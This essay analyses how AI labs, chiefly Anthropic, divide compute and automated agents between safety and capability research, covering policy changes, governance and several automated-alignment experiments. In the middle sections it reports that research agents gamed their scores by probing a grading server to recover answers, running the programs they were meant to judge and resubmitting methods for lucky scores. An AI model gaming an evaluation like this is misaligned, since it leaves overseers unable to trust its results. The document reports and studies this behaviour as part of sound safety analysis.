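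On this view, the company tends to fund work on a safety problem after the problem first causes an expensive failure. That may be good enough when failures start small and get worse slowly. But in a capabilities surge, there may be little time between a failure that costs money and one the company can't reverse.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic tried to protect some safety work from this pressure by restricting its own choices in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A safety team working on a required safeguard could therefore make a strong case for chips by arguing that the next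 launch depended on its work.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, meeting the highest standard for protecting a model from theft would probably require help from national security agencies.

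The policy also argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted by PC Gamer), and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning is close to that of the race model. However, in that model a credible commitment can also slow rivals down, and Anthropic gave up its commitment before reaching the levels at which it expected to struggle, so nobody found out whether other labs would have responded.

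Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress on them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It said the goals were ambitious but were not hard commitments. A team that falls behind on a goal can embarrass the company, but the team can no longer say that the policy forbids a launch.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was giving up hard barriers to releasing models and would rely on arguments it found reasonable, though he gave it credit for admitting this openly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought that Anthropic had always focused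 too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

The criticism became much harsher on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included Nobel and Turing laureates as well as Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI progress.

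The petition's signatories have such different aims that they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should research instead, and the petition is not evidence of how Anthropic allocates its chips. But they also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, which bears directly on its research agenda. If that reputation is worth money, the company has a stronger commercial reason to fund safety work that outsiders can see than safety work they can't.

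### What shareholders can demand

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money for chips by selling new shares and makes pay in shares less attractive to recruits, so shareholders can put pressure on a lab's budget without a vote.

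Shareholders other than the founders would have trouble winning a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. It also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

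These arrangements would make it very hard for shareholders to replace the board for approving a slow or unprofitable research programme. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public-benefit status could also lead some investors to value the shares less. The founders' control is limited, however, because if most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary voting shareholders (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

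The trust is less useful against pressure from inside the company. Its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can't order Anthropic to give a safety problem more compute. They can choose directors who care about the problem, but they haven't always used that power promptly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in October 2026 that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left six directors, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trust's governing agreement wasn't public, but loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

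Anthropic's structure therefore protects its founders from shareholder pressure more than it protects safety research from the founders' own decisions. The founders have more freedom than the heads of most listed companies to spend heavily on an unprofitable question. But no charter can protect them from a rival with a better AI system, and the race model suggests that competition puts more pressure on them than shareholders do.

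### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom but argues that it can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces then push others to match it. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques the company publishes, and the public can use its risk analyses to oversee the industry.

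Hiring is the most specific mechanism by which rivalry could set a lab's agenda. Many of the people Anthropic recruits say they chose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. On this account, a lab that neglects a safety problem hurts its business by losing good researchers to a lab that doesn't.

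Amodei admits that a company has more influence over others if it is ahead, but that getting ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that its idea of the top is still far too low. He also worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

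The strongest evidence for Amodei's argument is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later began to require similar ones. This timing is what we would expect if Amodei is right, but it can't by itself prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. Embedded evaluators may become another example. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, recommends similar steps. However, the accord carries no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI.

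Other practices did not spread. Microsoft's AI chief has rejected Anthropic's approach to model welfare outright. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. The institute also gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so years of good examples had not brought every company up to a passing grade. The institute is not neutral, because its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly.

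Rivals seem to have copied the measures that were visible and fairly easy to adopt. A framework takes some staff time to write, and a filter uses a little compute on each request. The commitment to pause could have made a company fall behind its rivals, and even Anthropic eventually gave it up. Research on failures that only far stronger models will have could also set a lab back if it needs a large share of the lab's chips, and it is hard to see from outside. A researcher with two job offers can compare the labs' published policies, but usually can't find out how many chips or agents either lab has assigned to a problem that makes no money.

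## The view that easily scored problems come first

The third view is that automated research goes where results are easy to score, and that this matters more than anyone's beliefs or commercial interests. A lab can put a thousand agents on a problem only if it can deal with a thousand results. That is easy when a program can grade them, but when a person has to read each one, most of the agents' work goes unread. On this view, even a lab with no rivals, run by people who worried equally about every danger, would make its first fast progress on problems that already had a score, and the best way to predict its agenda would be to look at which tests it trusts.

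Suppose a lab has 1,000 agents that each produce one result a day, and ten researchers who can each check four results a day. If a program can score the results, the researchers can check only the best 40, so every extra agent improves the chance of finding something good. If only people can judge the results, 40 agents produce as many as the researchers can check, and the other 960 add almost nothing. A manager could reasonably move those 960 agents to a less important problem that a program can score.

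The gap may also widen over time. Labs can train models by rewarding answers that a program marks as correct, so models tend to improve fastest at work that programs can check.

### Number-go-up research

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly ask whether a precise measure improved. Capability research has many such measures, including how well a model predicts the next word. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology or physics, people ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data. They often disagree, but further experiments and mathematics help settle their disagreements. Conceptual research lacks these tools, so people must rely on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some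 political debates, in which disagreements can last for generations.

Work can require deep new concepts without being conceptual research in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because physicists could test its predictions.

Some safety research is easy to score. For example, a lab can count how often a model flatters its users and try to lower the number. Other safety research is normal science, as when researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways. But people need conceptual research to decide which threats matter most, or to combine many experiments into an argument that a system is safe. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work and most worried about automating the conceptual work, because people have a poor record of judging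 conceptual work. Nobody can quickly check advice on governance and strategy either.

### What makes a problem easy to hand over

A numerical score doesn't by itself make a result easy to check. When many researchers took up interpretability a few years ago, a method that explained 40 to 60 percent of some behaviour looked impressive, although a safety researcher might need to explain 99 percent of it. The results weren't wrong, but they made the field seem further along than it was, and automated researchers could have produced many more like them.

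A problem also suits agents if many of them can work on it at once. A lab can try a hundred training methods side by side, but it can't divide a proof among agents if every step depends on the one before. Problems that split into short tasks are also a better fit, because agents can do work that takes a person hours before they can do work that takes months. These two features often go together, but not always. For example, a hundred agents could each build a different test environment, and each environment might still take weeks.

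The lab should also consider how much a solution would help with far more capable systems, since agents can make fast progress on something that hardly matters. Finally, someone has to persuade the lab to assign agents to the problem, which is harder if only a few specialists understand why it is important.

Three safety problems differ greatly on these criteria. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows, including things its makers don't know. A theory of agency would explain what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, so that people could recognise such a system and predict what it would do.

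| Criterion | Reducing sycophancy | Eliciting latent knowledge | A theory of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check results? | Yes, on questions with known answers | Only where people already know the truth | It can check proofs, but not whether the definitions are the right ones |
| Can many agents work at once? | Yes | On some experiments | Hardly, until someone settles the basic concepts |
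| Does it split into short tasks? | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Would a solution help with far more capable systems? | Somewhat | A great deal | Perhaps a great deal, but this is disputed |
| Can labs easily see the point? | Yes, because users notice flattery | Safety staff can | Few people can |

An example shows the difficulty with latent knowledge. Suppose a lab trains a model to inspect software for flaws, and rewards it when its verdict matches that of a human reviewer. The model might learn to report the flaws it detects, or to report whatever a reviewer would believe. Both habits earn the same score when the reviewer is right, but the score favours the second when the reviewer is wrong. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by deliberately giving a model a hidden objective and testing whether a method finds it. This gives them a trustworthy score, but they must assume that planted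 objectives resemble the ones models acquire by accident.

Automated researchers could prove hundreds of theorems about a proposed definition of agency, and software could check every proof, but the lab would still not know whether the definition identified the systems it should worry about. A lab that chose problems by how easily they could be scored would therefore put most of its automated researchers on sycophancy, even if its own safety staff thought latent knowledge mattered more.

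### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's April 2026 safety project shows how well agents can do on a problem that can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They note that a program can grade success on this problem, which isn't true of most alignment research.

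The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the student had four billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

For example, a teacher might be right 60 percent of the time, and its student might reach 80 percent if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 65 percent with only the teacher's help, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, or 0.25.

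Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in an isolated environment without the correct answers and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached 0.97. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

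Wen and colleagues started each agent on a different, deliberately vague research direction. When nine agents started without one, they soon converged on a few approaches and improved more slowly. Detailed instructions didn't help either, because a fixed workflow stopped agents from running a quick test before committing to an idea.

The agents' methods worked less well outside the original test. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to new datasets in mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance, though they suspected their implementation was part of the reason the gain was so small.

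The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some changed their answer to a single question, resubmitted everything and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they did not need the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Since the agents could check their score on the test as often as they liked, the success on new datasets is better evidence than the 0.97 score.

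Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations. If so, a shortage of good evaluations could limit a lab's safety research more than a shortage of researchers.

### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

Two members of that team then took part in a broader experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and hiding uncertainty. They said they studied such failures partly because public benchmarks could already measure many of them, and contrasted them with eliciting latent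 knowledge, which is hard to supervise. This choice is some evidence for the third view, because researchers who wanted to automate alignment began with problems that could be scored.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the others' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it did. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks and worked out how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

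(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which drops sharply when a method does badly on even one benchmark. If a method closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63 percent but the geometric mean is 43 percent. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and an AI monitor read their code before it ran.

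Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held under Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations to provoke misbehaviour. However, when agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise.

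For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison favours the agents because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and six researchers averaged 20 percent, but it also says Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result mainly as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

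The agents' main advantage may be their price. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of the chips they used for training. Few managers would hesitate to approve that if a benchmark already existed.

Human guidance made little difference once the problem and the score were fixed. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. If this holds more widely, a lab's staff will influence its research less by suggesting methods and more by choosing problems and deciding how to score them.

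In another test, closer to a lab's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. These figures cover only ten failures as Petri measured them, so they don't show that most of Anthropic's training is unnecessary.

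Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that the methods may have damaged abilities outside the three they checked. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. They also point out that agents can't use this approach to fix a failure so new or rare that nobody has written a benchmark for it.

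### When agents choose what to try

People chose the problem in both experiments. Agents may take over some of that work too, and good evidence already exists on the easier task of choosing experiments once the problem is fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested described each experiment it wanted, and a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts, from a group of 24, tried each task under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

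They measured how efficiently each model used its computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the models' final results has grown more slowly, doubling about every 15 months over the whole period.

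All of these tasks came with a reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks in which the model never saw its score or learned how they calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see their scores, and might have done worse without them.

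TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. If a lab asked its agents to choose problems, they might well prefer ones with scores. An agent asked where it could make the most progress would have good reason to name a problem where agents had already made progress. Agents also rely heavily on published research. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one technique from the literature. Agents that chose problems this way would favour those with many papers and benchmarks, and their results would add to the literature that later agents read.

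Nobody has directly tested whether easily scored problems come first, and a lab could counteract such a tendency. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered sufficiently novel, the winning methods became more original and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A lab could similarly tell its agents to propose problems that have no benchmark.

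Somebody would still have to judge the proposals. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources. A lab might therefore accept a poor research agenda from its agents because it looks sensible to the people in charge.

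People may not be much more adventurous than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for a component that didn't exist in earlier research and found none, and the human experts' submissions contained none either. On tasks with a clear score and a small budget, both the models and the experts mostly combined or adjusted known methods.

### Which research labs will automate first

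Capability research is easier to score than safety research, so the third view also predicts that labs will automate it first. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner forecasts that AI will make most areas of capability research ten times as fast before it does the same for safety research. Wehner rated five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means easier to speed up, and combined these ratings with those of several AI models. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

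Most of the difference comes from feedback, meaning how clearly researchers can tell success from failure. Capability research averages 7.5 on this factor and safety research about 3.4. With Wehner's weights, raising only safety research's feedback score to 7.5 would bring its overall average to about 6.4 and nearly close the gap. Safety research scores much better on another factor, because it depends less on compute.

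The numbers are guesses, and Wehner asks readers not to put much weight on them. The ratings for safety and capability research also overlap a lot, which the averages hide. Tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy models and interpretability all rate higher than improving the algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Alignment theory rates well below every other area. The forecast therefore suggests that automation would change the mix of safety research as well as leave it behind capability research.

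*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why the difference in feedback might persist. The most informative test of any research is to use its results and see what happens. A company can release a more capable product and observe whether it earns money, and it can usually recover from a failure. It can't release a superintelligent system to find out whether the system causes a catastrophe. Safety researchers must use safer, less direct tests, such as experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the system they care about.

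One reply is that capability research will lose some of its advantage. A commenter on Wehner's forecast pointed out that once models can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to measure an improvement is to give them harder tasks and wait much longer for the result. Many safety tests could stay short. This reply doesn't apply to research on running models more cheaply, or to pre-training, where labs can measure how well a model predicts text. Chen and colleagues also expect some safety tests to take a long time, because some of the worst failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

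Commercial interest may also help. Companies want AI to design products, plan strategy and cure diseases, all of which are hard to score. Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into judging such work better, and safety researchers could use the same techniques. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* makes the related argument that safety research does not differ drastically from research in other fields. Carlsmith sees two limits to this help. A lab might automate capability research first and turn to biology only when its systems were already dangerous. And a mistake in capability research usually wastes a training run, whereas a mistake in a safety argument could lead a lab to release a system it can't control.

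Carlsmith hopes that labs will use experimental safety research, which agents can already do fairly well, to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Many of these experiments need less compute than capability experiments. But the plan works only if someone assigns agents to it in time, and a lab that sends agents wherever scores improve fastest might not do so.

### Who writes the tests

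The main weakness of the third view is that people have to create the scores. The measure that Wen and colleagues used came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Jan Leike, one of that team's former leaders, also worked on Anthropic's project. Nine agents could work on this problem in 2026 because a few people had cared enough about supervising superhuman AI to find a way to score part of it. In this case, the third view explains what happened after that, but the first is needed to explain why the score existed.

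A leading lab could afford many tests like TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and build. Comparing the models with 24 experts would have cost about $220,000, at $9,123 an attempt and one attempt per expert. If such a lab has no test for a problem it has known about for years, the reason is probably its priorities more than the difficulty of measurement.

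Some questions remain hard to score however much a lab spends. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants safety researchers to build many more benchmarks, but gives the example of predicting whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Tests on today's models can provide evidence, but the models needed to settle the question don't exist yet.

Designing good tests also takes judgement that few people have. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual research, and thinks it is easy to imagine labs automating the rest of experimental research without automating benchmark design. So for some time a lab may have many agents that can raise scores but few people who can decide what the scores should measure. Those people could use public benchmarks, many of which come from outside the labs, but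 they would still have to decide which ones to trust.

Money affects which tests labs build. A lab has more reason to find a way of scoring long software projects than a way of scoring power seeking in systems it hasn't built. This makes the second and third views hard to separate, since both predict that labs will automate capability research first. They differ on problems that have a good benchmark but no commercial value. The third view predicts that labs will assign agents to these anyway, and the experiments on power seeking fit that prediction. But those experiments cost only $18,000, which a lab can spend on almost anything, so they show little about what most of its agents work on.

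People also have to trust the score, and agents can undermine that trust. According to Bowkis and colleagues, training agents to win human approval leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Some may be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Many favourable results don't necessarily solve this. Suppose ten studies find that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, but if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, it is about 20 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be more closely related than those of human researchers, because the agents may share training and even be copies of one model.

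How a lab reacts when agents raise a score very quickly will depend on its leaders and its rivals. A cautious lab might distrust the score and pay people to look for what it missed, while a lab in a hurry might accept it. Once agents have closed 96 percent of a gap, there is little left to gain on that measure, so a manager will be inclined to move them to another problem. If the benchmarks left out the most dangerous part of the failure, the good results would lead the lab to stop work before it had dealt with that part.

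## How much computing power labs give to safety research

Almost any lab can run a few small experiments on power seeking, so a lab's compute budget is better evidence of what most of its automated researchers do. Two of a lab's four allocation decisions set percentages: the share of compute that goes to research rather than customers, and the share of research compute that goes to safety. In September 2026, Anthropic published enough information for outsiders to make a rough estimate of both.

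### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic wanted other labs to measure the same things. It included compute partly because outsiders could check that measure, and called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

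The estimate that safety research took about 6 percent of research compute covers only the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to IT之家, Anthropic considered the figure conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers.

A single week can also be unusual. Suppose a lab's safety teams use 6 units of compute every week and its capability teams use 94. If, one week, a large training run uses another 40 units that normally serve customers, safety's share of research compute falls from 6 percent to 4.3 percent, even though the safety teams still use 6 units.

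Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent, but news outlets disagree about what it measures. IT之家 says 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research goes to safety, while EconoTimes says AI-driven research uses 12 percent of all research compute. IT之家 explains the method in much more detail, so its version is more likely to be right.

If so, AI-driven research can't use more than half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 percent of anything larger would exceed safety's 6 percent of the total. If it uses a quarter, safety gets 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the rest. Safety's larger share of the AI-driven work is a little surprising on the third view, since capability research is easier to score and should attract the agents first. But capability research still gets 88 percent of the compute for AI-driven work, and the difference between 12 and 4 percent may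 only mean that it includes big training runs, which use many chips and need few agents.

Anthropic used a different method to find that Claude led 26 percent of research work. It extracted about 15,000 model development tasks from a sample of July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation.

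The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026. By August, it was at least collaborating with people on more than 90 percent.

These ratings measure who does the work, not what it is for. Anthropic could raise the 26 percent by letting agents take over routine repairs to its training code, without benefiting safety research. Claude both gathered and judged the evidence, so any tendency to overrate its own contribution could have affected the result at both steps.

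Anthropic called the measurements prototypes and planned to have evaluators from several organisations monitor them. But in its assessment that autumn, METR reached no conclusion about how the company divided compute between capability and safety, so the 6 percent remains Anthropic's own estimate.

### Safety's share of all compute

Converting 6 percent of research compute into a share of all compute requires knowing what fraction of compute goes to research. Anthropic's securities filing doesn't give that fraction directly, because the company's "single, fungible pool" of compute also covers customers and internal use.

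Gan uses the accounts in the filing to set a limit. Since paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent went elsewhere. If research took exactly 73 percent, then safety got

0.73 × 0.06 = 0.044

or about 4.4 percent of all compute.

This is a rough estimate, because the inputs measure different things. The 73 percent includes free users and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which isn't research. If research took only 50 percent of compute, safety's share would be 3 percent. But 27 percent is the most that paying customers could have taken, so research's share may have been higher.

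The accounts also cover January to June, while the safety estimate covers a week in July. Sacra, an investment research site, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than the $8.9 billion for the whole first half. Anthropic may have divided the new compute differently from the old.

Finally, the accounts measure dollars, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing power at different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet may have ended the year with about three quarters as much data centre power capacity. Anthropic may use cheaper or less efficient chips, or may have added most of its capacity late in the year. If safety teams use older, cheaper chips than the teams training the next model, their share of spending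 will be lower than their share of chip-hours.

Under Anthropic's own strict definition, safety research probably got between 3 and 5 percent of the company's compute in mid-2026.

Anthropic's pool of compute is also a little harder to reallocate than the company's phrase suggests. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025 went to running Claude for customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic pays for these chips but may not be able to move them to research. It also buys most of its compute under contracts that last several years, and it warns investors that some of its infrastructure may turn out to suit its needs poorly. A manager who wants to enlarge the safety budget quickly may therefore be unable to use some of the company's chips.

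### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Chinese labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers use for research, training and serving customers. The totals are in H100 equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The research shares in the table come from Epoch AI's work and Gan's summary of it.

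| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Research share of compute, 2025 | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | About half | No estimate |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | No estimate | No estimate |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | About 60 percent | About 6 percent in one week of July 2026 |
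| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | No estimate | No estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | No estimate | No estimate |

Neither Epoch AI nor Gan gives a safety share for any lab except Anthropic, and Epoch AI's estimates leave out Chinese labs. OpenAI's 20 percent figure is not comparable, because it was a pledge about the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

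Comparing labs' spending of compute on safety would help test the view that leaders' beliefs set the agenda. If OpenAI gave safety 2 percent of its research compute and Anthropic gave it 6 percent, their leaders' priorities would be an obvious explanation. If both gave it 6 percent, competition or the needs of the research itself would look more important. Nobody can make this comparison yet because a figure is available for only one lab.

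Even the total compute of some labs is hard to estimate. OpenAI has disclosed that its chips used about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined these figures with Nvidia's sales to estimate how many chips of each kind OpenAI had. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error in this estimate because OpenAI had some reason to understate a competitor's compute.

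Compute is even harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, because their parent companies also use the same chips for products such as advertising. Epoch AI tried to leave out those uses but isn't sure how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's existing business. Any estimate of the share that goes to safety would therefore be uncertain too. If DeepMind announced that it used 25,000 H100 equivalents for safety research, that would be about 2.5 percent of its compute by Epoch AI's lowest estimate and 1 percent by its highest.

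How labs split compute between customers and research is somewhat better known, and the split can change quickly. Research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, according to Gan, but about half of its compute in 2025. At Anthropic, the share of compute not used to serve paying customers rose from at least 62 percent in 2025 to at least 73 percent in early 2026. The share of a lab's total compute that goes to safety can therefore change considerably even if safety's share of research compute stays the same.

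Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Labs are reluctant to interrupt a large training run, but they can choose different experiments every week. Managers therefore have more freedom to shift research compute towards safety than they would if one giant run used most of it.

### Which research counts as safety

These percentages depend on where a lab draws the disputed line between safety and capability research. Training a model to admit when it is unsure of an answer, for example, makes it both less misleading and more useful. Similarly, a lab could use better ways to supervise a model smarter than its supervisor to train more capable models as well as safer ones.

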